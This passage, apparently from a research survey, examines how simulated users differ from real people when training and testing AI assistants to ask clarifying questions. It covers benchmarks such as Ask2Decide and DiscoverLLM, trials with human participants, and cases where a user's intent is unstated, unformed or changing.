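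Short answers can still be informative. In the planning tasks of *From Questions to Decisions*, people wrote about a third less than the simulated user but revealed slightly more facts per reply. In *Lost in Simulation*, people and simulated users wrote about the same number of words per turn, so a simulated user's wordiness may depend on its model and instructions.

The last row of the table probably matters most for an assistant that is learning when to ask. It comes from Ask2Decide, the benchmark that uses a solver to calculate what each missing fact is worth. An agent has to produce a plan, such as a timetable for two vehicles, and an "operator" knows facts that aren't in the records, such as that one vehicle must be back at the depot by 10:00. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 tasks and wrote 321 replies. They read notes containing the hidden facts, answered the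 agent in their own words, and accepted or rejected its plans. Under the rules, they could answer only questions about a specific object, so a general question such as "any other constraints?" was not supposed to reveal any hidden facts.

When the agent proposed a wrong plan, people often just said that it was wrong or hinted at the problem. In 43% of these replies, they left out the fact that would have corrected the plan, while a language model simulating the user with a simple prompt left it out in only 7%.

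The agent's first plan was unworkable in 32.9% of sessions with people and 48.5% of runs with the simulated operator. The simulated operator therefore looks harder to deal with before the first plan, but the gap is a little under two standard errors, even if we ignore that the sessions shared tasks. After up to two revisions, the plan was still unworkable in 7.6% of sessions with people (6 of 79) and 6.1% of simulated runs (4 of 66), which is no real difference.

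The participants weren't professional schedulers, so the app could help them by showing whether a plan would work and suggesting which note a question was about. A participant could see that a plan was wrong without working out why, and reject it without an explanation. A dispatcher who knew about the 10:00 deadline might mention it straight away. The 43% is good evidence that people don't always supply corrections, but the rate could be quite different in a shop.

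### Fitting a simulated user to human replies

Ask2Decide uses the sessions to build CalOp, a simulated operator that answers more like people do. CalOp is based on how often nine of the participants did things such as reject a plan outright, give a hint or state the missing fact. At each turn, a program draws CalOp's behaviour at random according to those rates, along with a target length for the reply. A language model then selects the notes that the agent's message literally asks about. A second call to the model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style. The language model therefore no longer decides how helpful to be, which is where the simple version had differed most from people.

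CalOp left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to wrong plans, close to the human 43%. The researchers combined this with ten other measures, such as length and repetition, in one distance:

D = (1/11) Σ |aₘ − hₘ| / max(|hₘ|, 0.05)

Here aₘ is the simulated operator's average on measure m, and hₘ is the human average. The 0.05 keeps a very small human average from producing a very large ratio. The distance fell from 0.395 for the simple operator to 0.213 for CalOp. Leaving out corrections contributes about 0.076 to the first figure and 0.011 to the second, so the change in this habit accounts for roughly a third of the improvement.

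This comparison covers all 321 replies, including those used to set CalOp's rates, and CalOp was the best of several versions. So it doesn't establish how closely CalOp would match new people. CalOp also gave a wrong or invented answer about 1% of the time. In one task, its answer mentioned a football match but not that the person couldn't attend.

*JumpStarter* (2024), a project on planning with an AI assistant, takes a similar approach. Its simulated user draws on 16 logged sessions. People in those sessions saved about 75% of the drafts the assistant wrote, so the simulated user doesn't accept everything either.

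Telling a model to act more like a person worked less well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* tested this on 50 τ-bench tasks by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, sound uncertain and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 points to 29. The paper calls this a small initial experiment, and better instructions might work better.

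### Replaying real interviews

Averages can match even when a simulated user reveals information at the wrong moments. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared individual answers instead in *REQELICITGYM*. Their benchmark tests how well a model interviews a client who wants a website. The client starts with a brief request, and the rest of the requirements are on a hidden list.

To check their simulated client, the researchers took transcripts of 33 interviews with people, 15 about a hair and nail salon and 18 about a chain of ski resorts. They replayed the interviewers' 555 turns one by one, had the simulated client answer in place of the person, and checked whether the two revealed a requirement at the same points.

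Agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The simulated client's error rates were 8% for revealing a requirement too early and 13% for failing to reveal one that the person had revealed. This is much closer to human behaviour than the Ask2Decide results might suggest.

However, the simulated client had help with the hardest part, judging whether a question was relevant to a hidden requirement. Before each reply, it received an annotation marking the question as relevant or not, and its prompt has a space for the requirement itself. The test therefore shows that a language model usually reveals information when an annotation indicates that it should, but not that the model could have judged the question unaided or that its answers contained what the person had said. Replaying a fixed interview also prevents errors from building up, because the interviewer's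 next question stays the same whatever the simulated client answers.

The people in the transcripts may not have been clients with real projects. Jin and colleagues list the study that supplied the interviews among those that used students or role-players.

The simulated client is also told to say politely that it doesn't care about anything irrelevant to its list. Other benchmarks have blunter rules. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), the simulated user is given the question the assistant should have asked, and replies "irrelevant" to any question that doesn't resemble it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tell theirs to say "That is irrelevant" if its background information contains no answer. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, by contrast, any question gets the assistant the text that the researchers had removed.

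A customer whose typing wakes her child would be unlikely to say "That is irrelevant" if the assistant asked where she uses her keyboard. A simulated customer with the label "quiet switches, black" might have to give that answer, because the label doesn't include where the keyboard is used.

### Do tests of simulated users notice faults?

Several groups have proposed scores to help developers judge whether a simulated user is good enough. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, checked whether such scores fall when a simulated user has a known fault.

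The researchers began with real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like websites, games and designs. A language model wrote a profile of each person's goal, requirements and manner, and a simulated user with that profile repeated the task with a new agent. The researchers then ran the task again with one deliberate fault in the simulated user. The ten faults included pursuing another goal, dropping requirements, stopping early, revealing everything at the start, approving broken work and favouring one agent. A set of measures counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its scores clearly fell.

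Of three earlier sets of measures, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. None detected the simulated user that favoured one agent, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users told to approve broken work than for normal ones. SimulatorArena and VISTA both detected simulated users that revealed requirements too early, a fault Jain and Sandhu also reported in *UserProxyBench*.

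Zhou and colleagues also designed their own measures, which detected all ten faults. This is less impressive because they chose both the faults and the measures, and counted a fault as detected if any one of several scores fell. Detecting a fault from average scores is also much easier than recognising an individual faulty conversation. When they set their best measure strictly enough to reject 95% of conversations with faults in the user's goal, requirements or manner, it also rejected 90% of the normal ones.

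Two faults in a simulated user can cancel out. The normal simulated users wrote more messages than real people, so making them stop too early brought the length of their conversations closer to the human average and raised some of the realism scores.

They then compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions, and none was best on every kind of measure. These sessions are valuable because the people were pursuing their own goals, not assigned ones. One person wanted a program that draws coloured rings over a computer game, and complained that it was "just like not updating". One of the simulated users, standing in for this person, told the agent which function calls to correct. Across the sessions, that simulated user included code in its messages about three and a half times as often as the real people did.

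It can still be hard to tell whether a difference between a person and a simulated user is a fault. One person wanted to start a YouTube channel and chose alternate history as its topic, while the simulated version chose internet mysteries. VISTA and SWE-Together gave the simulated user full marks for keeping to the goal, but the new measures recorded a major change. But the person had picked the topic during the conversation, after rejecting another idea, and might have chosen differently with another agent. When a goal can shift like this, the original session may not show what the person would have wanted in the new one.

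### What an assistant would learn from the difference

The figures on missing corrections suggest how a simulated user could teach an assistant to guess. Suppose a customer wants one of four equally likely keyboards, and the assistant may try twice. If it first asks about switches and colour, and she answers both questions, it always sends the right one. If it guesses, it is right a quarter of the time. When the guess is wrong and she says exactly what she wants, the second try is right. If she just says no, the assistant has to choose from the three remaining keyboards.

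If the simulated customer corrects a wrong guess as often as Ask2Decide's simple operator did, the assistant ends up with the right keyboard in 96.5% of cases:

0.25 + 0.75 × (0.93 + 0.07 × 1/3) = 0.965

If people correct it as often as the participants did, the figure is 78.5%:

0.25 + 0.75 × (0.57 + 0.43 × 1/3) = 0.785

Asking first therefore gains 3.5 points with the simulated customer and 21.5 points with people. If the reward deducts 10 points for asking, training with the simulated customer will teach the assistant to guess, even though asking works better with people. The rates come from planning tasks and may not hold in a shop, but any simulated user that corrects mistakes too readily would bias training towards guessing.

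Similarly, in Ask2Decide, the model GLM-5.3 Flash asked an average of 0.6 questions per task, and 98% of its first plans were unworkable. After up to two revisions, 58% were still unworkable. The final result also reflects information the model got from rejections, so the researchers score the first plan separately.

Other differences between people and simulated users would affect which questions the assistant asks. If one question covers size, colour and payment, GPT-4o will answer every part, but a person who types three words may answer only one. An assistant trained with users who almost always know the answer also gets little practice responding to "I am not sure".

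These findings are a reason to test trained assistants with people, but a difference in behaviour between people and simulated users doesn't by itself show that a trained asking policy fails with people. The agents in these comparisons weren't specially trained in when to ask, so the studies don't measure what such training adds. If a cooperative simulated customer raises the success of trained and untrained assistants by the same 14 points, the gain from training is unchanged. The gain is misleading only if the simulated customer helps one more than the other.

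Some conclusions hold when the simulated user changes. *From Questions to Decisions* replaced its simple operator with CalOp on 24 tasks, and missing information still clearly led to more unworkable first plans, although the exact scores changed. The number of unworkable first plans rose from 14 with the simple operator to 16 with CalOp. When the agent had all the facts at the start, at most 2 were unworkable with either operator.

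Because of this gap, tests with simulated users could understate a policy's value. When the customer in the keyboard example is simulated, an assistant that has learned to ask first gains only 3.5 points over one that guesses. It would gain 21.5 points with people who often leave out the correction.

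## Trials of trained assistants with people

To find out how much a simulated user's habits affect what an assistant learns, researchers can train copies of one assistant with different simulated users and then let people use the copies.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They judge a simulated user by how well people work with an assistant trained with it.

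### One assistant, several simulated users

Suh and colleagues started every assistant in their main comparison from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters. They kept the training method, judges and marking instructions the same and changed only the simulated user.

The goals came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's models. In one, a user asked for a website as a PDF, received a list of steps, wrote "Can you do that for me?" and left when the assistant apologised. A language model read each finished conversation and summarised what the user seemed to want, in this case to convert a website into a PDF.

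This summary was the goal label. The simulated user and the two language models acting as judges could see it, but the assistant couldn't. After up to five exchanges, the judges scored the assistant from 0 to 10, based on whether its replies suited the user's intent and were useful and clear.

The main experiment used four simulated users, all based on the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- **Role-play.** The model follows instructions to act as a user and writes every message, including the first.
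- **Role-play with real openings.** The first message comes from a real WildChat user, and the model writes the rest.
- **Role-play with personas.** This version also has real openings, but its instructions vary. Some tell it to be impatient or to type carelessly.
- **Fine-tuned.** The model has had further training on the messages that people wrote in about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It also starts from a real opening.

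The instructions for the simplest role-play came from CollabLLM, the 2025 project by Wu and colleagues, and many other training projects use something similar.

### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants online. Each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with the help of two unnamed assistants. At every turn, the participant saw the two replies side by side and chose one, and the conversation continued from that reply. Each conversation lasted at least five turns.

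The assistant trained with the simplest role-play won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, counting a tie as half a win. The 95% confidence interval was 46.5% to 54.9%, so there was no detectable gain, though a small one is possible. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the role-play-trained one (53.4% to 61.1%).

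A win rate of 58.1% means that in 100 choices, people preferred the trained assistant about 16 more times than the untrained one, which is a worthwhile but not dramatic improvement. The intervals cover chance variation between conversations but not between training runs. Each assistant came from a single run, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

The result is also weak evidence about whether the assistants learned to ask what people want, because the reward was for overall quality and Suh and colleagues didn't report how often any of the assistants asked a clarifying question. When participants explained their choices, they mostly mentioned length, structure and tone. One preferred a reply because it had "obvious sections with bolded headlines".

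The side-by-side display may bias participants against questions. Like the raters in RLHF, a participant who compares a question with a finished draft can't see the better draft that an answer might have led to. An assistant that asks good questions could therefore lose some of these comparisons, but without a count of questions, we can't tell whether that happened.

### The same assistants on real requests

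Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 conversations with real users. Each assistant reads a conversation up to the user's last message and writes one reply. Three language models that were not used in training then check the reply against a list of requirements for that conversation. The assistant whose reply meets more of the requirements wins the comparison.

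| Training | Wins over the untrained assistant | Requirements satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Role-play with personas, newer 32B model | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned, 32B model | 75.0% | 64.8% |
| Single replies to real conversations, with no simulated user | 67.9% | 61.0% |

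The order is the same as in the trial with people, and a second set of assistants, built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, also gave that order. The fine-tuned simulated user produced its largest gains in creative writing, role-playing and editing, but had no clear advantage over the simplest role-play in mathematics and coding.

WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulated user because its conversations come from WildChat, as do the messages used for fine-tuning, though WildChat's creators held back the part that WildBench uses. With new people and a narrower range of tasks, the win rate over the untrained assistant fell from 68.4% to 58.1%.

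The last row of the table is evidence against crediting these gains to practice in conversation. To train that assistant, Suh and colleagues had the model write only the next reply in real conversations, and rewarded that reply. Nobody answered it, so the model could not learn more about what the user wanted by asking a clarifying question. Yet this assistant did about as well on WildBench as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulated user, which won 50.7% of the comparisons between the two.

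Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench suits the single-reply method, because the test has the same format as the training and gives no credit for a question whose benefit comes later. In full conversations with five different simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the single-reply assistant. But no people tried the single-reply assistant, so much of what people liked about the other one may have come from training on real users' messages rather than from learning to plan a conversation.

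### Does a bigger simulated user help?

The assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulated user beat the one trained with a 14-billion version in 56.8% of comparisons (±2.8 points). The 7-billion and 14-billion versions gave similar results. Larger versions were also better at predicting what real users wrote next, which may be why they were more useful for training.

Suh and colleagues report that a larger role-playing model brought no significant gain. They attribute this to stronger models writing more fluently but no more like real users. But the contrast is less sharp than they suggest. Between the newer 14-billion and 32-billion role-playing models, the assistant trained with the larger one won 53.3% of the time, give or take 2.7 points, so there may have been a small gain here too. The two ranges overlap, and each again comes from one training run per assistant.

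### Changing the simulated user after training

To find out whether each assistant had merely adapted to the simulated user it trained with, Suh and colleagues paired it with others. The judges gave these average scores out of 100. The last row is for a second fine-tuned simulated user, built from later conversations that don't overlap with the first set.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play | Trained with fine-tuned |
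|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two kinds of training looked almost equal when Suh and colleagues tested the assistants with the role-playing user, the only kind of test in many earlier projects. With the fine-tuned simulated users, the gap was about 10 points. Suh and colleagues therefore propose testing with unfamiliar simulated users as a cheap substitute for a trial with people.

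Tests with new simulated users put the assistants in the right order but exaggerated the benefit of training with role-play. The assistant trained with role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one with each of the fine-tuned partners, but people showed no detectable preference for it. Part of that gain may come from training the assistant to suit the judges, because the same models scored the tests and gave the rewards in training. The tests also covered many kinds of request, while people used the assistants only to write documents.

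### What the comparison isolates

The role-play-trained assistant and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulated user learned from the same kind of labelled goals, so the labels can't explain why people preferred one assistant to the other. The preference came from differences in how the simulated users behaved.

The simulated users differed in more than one way, however. The simplest role-play wrote its own opening messages, while the fine-tuned user began with real ones. On WildBench, real openings alone raised the share of satisfied requirements from 53.6% to 56.6%, which is 3.0 of the 7.9 points between the simplest role-play and the fine-tuned user. People compared only those two, so the trial can't show how much of their preference came from the real openings. The role-playing users also hardly ever ended a conversation, whereas the fine-tuned one usually stopped where a real person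 had.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train an assistant to ask questions. Training can help people even when the labels are imperfect, and a developer may gain more from making the simulated user behave realistically than from adding detail to the goals. But Suh and colleagues didn't train any assistant without labels, so their experiment can't measure how much the labels themselves helped or hurt.

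Their labels also have a weakness, which is that a model can infer a goal only from what the user wrote. If the person who wanted a PDF needed it for a court filing but never said so, the summary doesn't include that, and the judges had no basis for rewarding an assistant that found out.

### A reward for what a question leads to

The user study by Wu and colleagues is more relevant to asking, because their reward does favour useful questions. They average R\*, their score for a whole conversation, over three simulated continuations of each candidate reply, each a couple of exchanges long:

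R\*(t | g) ≈ S(final result, y) − min(λ × length, 1) + E

Here t is the conversation and g is the user's goal. S measures how close the final result is to y, a reference solution. Length is the number of tokens, λ sets how heavily the reward penalises length, and E is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the assistant was.

In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words but doesn't say which of several tools to use. One reply gives code based on several assumptions, and another asks the user about the choices. A language model that rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness scored the code higher. Both replies scored zero for correctness, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The look-ahead reward was higher for the question, because the simulated user's answer led to a correct function.

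For writing tasks, the label is a full published article. The simulated user reads it as an example of what would satisfy them, and the reward measures how much of the assistant's wording matches it. People rarely have a finished article in mind before they ask for help, so many would have to think about questions of length and structure that the simulated user can already answer.

The trained assistants learned to ask for clarification more often. On a set of questions about short stories, one of them asked in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, and in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%.

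### The study with 201 writers

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people to write documents with one of three assistants, all based on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One was the original model, another had instructions to ask questions and be proactive, and the third was the trained version. Participants had at least eight exchanges with their assistant and rated the result from 1 to 10.

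The trained assistant's documents had an average rating of 8.50. Of its users, 56.9% rated the document as very good, compared with 39.3% of the original model's users. The widely quoted "17.6% increase in user satisfaction" matches the difference between these percentages. The average ratings differed much less. Wu and colleagues reported gains of 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction over the better of the two untrained versions on each measure.

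The published percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people. At those sizes, the 17.6-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points, so the evidence for better documents is moderate at best. The evidence for engagement is a little stronger, with 63.8% of people finding the trained assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the original.

People also spent 10.4% less time with the trained assistant than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the one instructed to ask questions. Participants complained that the instructed one repeated its questions. The time difference suggests that the trained assistant's exchanges were quicker, but we can't tell from it whether questions let people finish in fewer exchanges, because everyone had to complete at least eight and some might have stopped sooner.

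These results seem to conflict with those of Suh and colleagues, who used almost the same instructions for their role-playing user and modelled their trial on this one, yet found no gain. Several differences between the trials could explain the conflict. Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant, and their reward took account of length, engagement and the finished result, while Suh and colleagues used only a rating of helpfulness. Participants also judged whole conversations in one trial and pairs of replies in the other.

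The trained assistant in the earlier study had another advantage over the two untrained versions. Before practising on its own, it learned from conversations in which the much stronger GPT-4o played the assistant. Some of what people liked may therefore have been better writing copied from GPT-4o rather than the questions the assistant asked.

### When people decide how many questions to answer

The picture trial by Pranav M R and colleagues did not use the eight-exchange rule. Each participant used both the trained assistant and the untrained model, so differences between people affect the comparison less.

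With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture, compared with 4.9 with the untrained model, and the average session fell from 534 to 440 seconds. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match with the reference description, the final description scored 0.035 higher than the participant's opening request, about twice the gain of 0.018 with the untrained model.

The answers seem to have caused this, since the advantage was clear when people had answered three to five questions but not when they had answered one or none. But the questions demanded more of people, as they were about 21 words longer on average and the replies about 17 words longer.

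Training helped much less with people than in simulation. With simulated users, it added between 0.04 and 0.195 to the improvement in the match, depending on the measure and conditions. With people, it added between 0.014 and 0.034. The skill may still have carried over, because it had less room to help. The participants' opening requests were already detailed, with a median length of 74 words, and they answered a median of three questions, while some simulated users answered as many as 15.

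People also stopped for different reasons than the simulated impatient user, which stopped at random regardless of how useful the questions had been. People stopped sooner with the better assistant, possibly because they felt they had already said what mattered. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest building this behaviour into future simulated users.

The trial tested which questions the assistant asked but not when it chose to ask them, because it had to ask one at every turn until the participant stopped or it reached 15 questions. In simulation, where the trained assistants could choose when to stop, they mostly stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details.

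### Assigned aims and people's own

An assigned aim is one that researchers give a participant, and a personal aim is one the participant would have had without the trial. An assigned aim, such as "quiet switches, black" written on the card, is also a goal label, but a person reads it rather than a program.

The three trials differ in how much of the aim they assign.

| Trial | Supplied by the researchers | Supplied by the participants | Measure of success |
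|---|---|---|---|
| Pranav M R and colleagues | A picture to reproduce | Wording and when to stop | Similarity to the picture |
| Wu and colleagues | A type of document and a list of topics | Choice of topic, details and wording | Participants' ratings |
| Suh and colleagues | A type of document and a list of topics | Choice of topic, details and wording | Participants' choices between replies |

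In the picture trial, participants could look at the target throughout. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that people who delegate a task may be unsure what they want, change their minds, or want the assistant to make some decisions for them. An assistant that suggested a better picture than the target would have scored worse in their trial.

In the two writing trials, participants' goals were somewhere between assigned and personal. Participants picked a topic, such as learning a language as an adult, and then answered questions about what they planned to write. Wu and colleagues required at least six answers, each longer than eight words. They also told participants to share these answers gradually and to make a real effort to answer the assistant's questions.

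These rules made the participants rather like simulated users. Each had a written account of the goal, began with an incomplete request as instructed, and was ready to answer questions. People who use an assistant in daily life usually haven't written down details such as who their audience is. The preparation probably made questions easier to answer, and so made them seem less of a burden on users than they would be in normal use.

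Unlike in the benchmarks, however, the notes didn't decide the score. Participants could change their minds and still give the document a high rating. One praised the trained assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of", which a check against the notes would not have credited.

In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), computing students rated the clarifying questions a trained coding assistant asked about vague requests. A language model had written the requests, and the students had no aim of their own, so their ratings can't show whether answering the questions would have led to better code.

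*Is That Clear?* (2026) compares an assistant that asks questions with one that answers immediately. Participants received everyday scenarios with written constraints, so their aims were assigned. The researchers assembled the assistant's responses from paragraphs that language models had written in advance. Each participant received three responses, two of which broke a constraint by design. This gave the researchers good control over what participants read, but the study doesn't test an assistant trained to ask questions.

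UserRL, another project that trains assistants with simulated users, also included a study with people. According to Pranav M R and colleagues, the study had only five participants and used a simplified procedure that could leak information about the goals.

None of these trials required participants to bring a task they already had, although Wu and colleagues encouraged them to write something they could use in real life. Privacy is one obstacle to using people's own tasks. Suh and colleagues chose writing tasks partly because open-ended requests, such as help with a personal email, tend to contain private information. Wu and colleagues planned to publish the conversations, so they asked participants to leave out identifying details and suggested that a personal statement could be about a fictional character. A customer whose typing wakes her child might well not mention the child in a conversation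 that researchers will publish.

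## Intent that is unstated, unformed or changing

A goal label can be accurate and still miss what somebody wants. The label for the customer who doesn't mention her child is accurate, because she does want quiet switches. A label can miss what a person wants for at least three reasons: she may have a purpose she hasn't mentioned, she may not have formed a preference yet, or she may change her mind after somebody writes the label.

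*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems and sorts the details a request can leave open. A detail is underexpressed if the user has an answer in mind but hasn't given it. It is indeterminate if she has no answer yet but would accept some options and refuse others. It is underconstrained if any reasonable choice would suit her.

When an assistant asks "What colour would you like?", a user who already wants black will say so, one who is undecided will start to think about it, and one who doesn't care will lose a few seconds. Most training on goal labels treats every missing detail as a preference the user has but hasn't stated, because the simulated user is given the answer in advance.

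### A purpose behind the question

Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Say It My Way*, studied how 11 blind people used Be My AI, a phone app that describes photographs and answers questions about them. The participants practised with the app in a lab at the University of Maryland, used it in daily life for 10 days and then gave an interview. The researchers collected 418 interactions and notes on what people had been trying to do.

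In an article for the university, Robinson (2026) describes a man who photographed his pan and asked whether the sausages were brown yet. The app told him that some spots were still slightly pink. He kept taking photographs and asking again, about four times in all, until the sausages were done. He told the researchers afterwards that he had wanted advice, for example to stir a little more and wait about five minutes.

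A benchmark designer turning this into a task would probably use the sausages' colour as the label. Correct answers would then pass all four times. A trained assistant would have no reason to ask anything, because the request is clear and the photograph contains the answer. Asking "Would you like to know how much longer they need?" would use up a turn and earn no reward.

Some participants learned to state their purpose themselves. One photographed her kitchen and wrote that she wanted to remodel it and needed suggestions. Another said that stating a goal lets you "narrow the lane dramatically". The researchers had shown participants this technique in the lab, which partly explains its popularity.

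Not everyone wanted broader help. Robinson also describes a woman who asked the app separate questions about how big her bread dough was, what its surface looked like and whether it had air bubbles, because she considered this the only way to be sure. General baking advice in response to her first question would have got in her way. An assistant can't safely assume that everyone who asks a narrow question wants a broader answer.

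In the interviews, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues asked participants to look back on past interactions and describe the ideal response. The cook may have known at the stove that he wanted a cooking time, or he may have thought of it only when asked to imagine a better answer. The study doesn't show which, and 11 people are too few to show how common hidden purposes are.

### A preference that has not formed yet

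The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often form their preferences on the spot, from the options and trade-offs in front of them. *DimSteer* (2026), a project on controls for AI-written text, applies this to writing. Someone may not know that she wants a warmer message until she sees that she can adjust the warmth.

*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The assistant asks what tone he wants, but the question fails because he doesn't know yet. He says he isn't sure, "something different". He finds an emotional draft too much and a cooler one too distant. He realises only after several more turns that he wants an essay that reveals a lot about him but stays restrained.

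To train assistants for such users, they built a simulated user whose intentions form a tree, from general to specific. "Includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet", which leads in turn to "a cat" and "indoors". The user starts out knowing only a few of the general intentions. At each turn, the ones she could discover next are

N(I) = {v : parent(v) ∈ I, v ∉ I}

Here I is the set of intentions she knows about, v is any intention in the tree, and parent(v) is the more general intention above it. If the assistant suggests an intention in N(I), or shows her something that satisfies it, she discovers it and can ask for it from then on. She can't express anything she hasn't discovered, so if the assistant asks "What kind of pet?", she replies vaguely.

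Near misses also help. If she would like a cat and the assistant shows her a dog, the program adds 0.25 to a running total. It compares this total with a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each intention. The first time the total passes the threshold, she becomes vaguely aware of what she wants, and the second time she can say it outright. With a threshold of 0.6 and one near miss per turn, each step takes three turns.

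The reward for a reply is the number of intentions it uncovers, minus a penalty for length:

R = (number known after − number known before) − min(λ × max(0, n − τ), 1)

The first τ of the reply's n tokens carry no penalty, and each token after that lowers the score by λ. In most of the training, τ was 250 and λ was 0.001. Suppose the user already knows she wants a pet, and the assistant writes 450 tokens about a cat asleep on a sofa. The reply uncovers "a cat" and "indoors", so it scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, whereas asking "What kind of pet?" scores 0.

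### How well the training worked

Kim and colleagues built the trees from finished works: 500 stories, 500 news articles and 500 drawings. A language model listed the requirements that each work met, made them steadily more general and arranged them in trees, with about 27 intentions per work. Two other models then proposed replies in simulated conversations. The researchers used the reward to choose the better reply at each turn and trained small Llama and Qwen models on the results.

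The scores below are the percentage of intentions the simulated user had discovered after five turns, excluding those that every model or no model uncovered.

| | Stories | Technical writing | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, trained by CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama, trained by DiscoverLLM | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, instructed to help users discover their intent | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
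| Qwen, trained by DiscoverLLM | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

Training helped in five of the six comparisons, but its effect on the finished work was smaller. For stories, Qwen's final versions met 33.7% of the specific requirements with training, compared with 30.8% with instructions alone.

The second row matters most for assistants that learn to ask. CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues' method, assumes that the user's goal is complete from the start. The model it produced did slightly worse than Llama without this training on all three kinds of work. Learning to draw out a complete goal didn't help it with a goal that was still forming. However, much of this result comes from the rules of the simulation, under which the simulated user can't answer an open question about anything undiscovered. A real person who has never thought about tone can often say something useful when asked.

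DiscoverLLM's gains partly carried over to new tasks. Kim and colleagues trained Llama on stories alone and tested it on 50 tasks such as travel plans and web pages. The best version scored 54.6, compared with 48.8 for the untrained model given instructions. A version trained only to imitate example conversations scored 35.0.

They then asked 75 people to write a story, a poem or an essay with one of three assistants. Participants chose a topic but received no goal to act out, which makes this a better test of unformed preferences than a trial with a target picture. Of those who used the trained assistant, 84% rated the conversation 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained assistant and 72% for the instructed one. These percentages fit groups of 25, which would make the trained assistant's lead over the untrained one a single person. Kim and colleagues also report higher ratings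 for the finished writing and less time spent. One participant said the trained assistant "anticipated what I was thinking", and another complained that it deleted an idea they had only wanted to adjust.

### Intentions found or created

DiscoverLLM assumes that people discover intentions they were already disposed towards. This is always true in the simulation, because the tree of intentions is complete before the conversation starts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a person may instead begin with no direction and build one from whatever the assistant offers, which gives the assistant more influence over the result.

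In one of their simulated conversations, the assistant offers three versions of a story about a corporate fugitive, and the user discovers a wish for a cyberpunk setting, though that wish was already in the tree. If a person had made the same choice, we couldn't tell whether she would have been just as happy with a western, had the assistant offered one.

The method also assumes that people never abandon an intention once they have discovered it, so the number of known intentions can never fall. An assistant therefore keeps its full reward even if it talks someone into a preference they later regret.

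To check this assumption, the researchers read all 75 conversations from their trial and found a genuine reversal in four. With so few conversations, the true rate for sessions like these could plausibly be between 2% and 13%. That is low enough to justify the simplification for a short writing task. But participants spent only about 15 minutes on the whole study, and no money or other people depended on what they wrote. Also, the researchers could identify only the reversals that participants typed.

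### A change of mind

Suppose a man asks an assistant to find him a flat within walking distance of his office. He means it, and the label records this goal correctly. Then he sees the rents and decides he would rather take the train and have a second bedroom.

If he tells the assistant and it follows his new preference, it will fail a check against the original label. If he doesn't, an assistant that sticks to his stated requirement will keep sending him flats he no longer wants. Unlike the essay writer, he had a clear preference at the start, so a good first question would have revealed it and still led to the wrong flat.

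Ram and colleagues found that current systems almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a settled commitment. An assistant that tracked this difference could check whether walking distance was still essential once the user had seen the rents, without questioning a fixed moving date. The person marking the conversation would still have to choose whether to count the user's first preference, his last, or the one he holds after six months in the flat.

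### When a question shapes the preference

An assistant might ask the same man, "Would you like a second bedroom?" Even if he says yes and later likes the flat, the question may have given him the idea rather than revealed what he already wanted. He might have agreed just as readily to a balcony.

How much his answer reveals depends on how often people agree to things they hadn't wanted before. Suppose 30% of customers already wanted a second bedroom, and 90% of these say yes when asked. If only 10% of the others say yes, then by Bayes' theorem the probability that a person who agrees had the wish beforehand is

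(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%

If 60% of the others say yes because a second bedroom sounds nice, the figure is 39%, not much higher than the 30% we started with. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any suggestion that is easy to accept.

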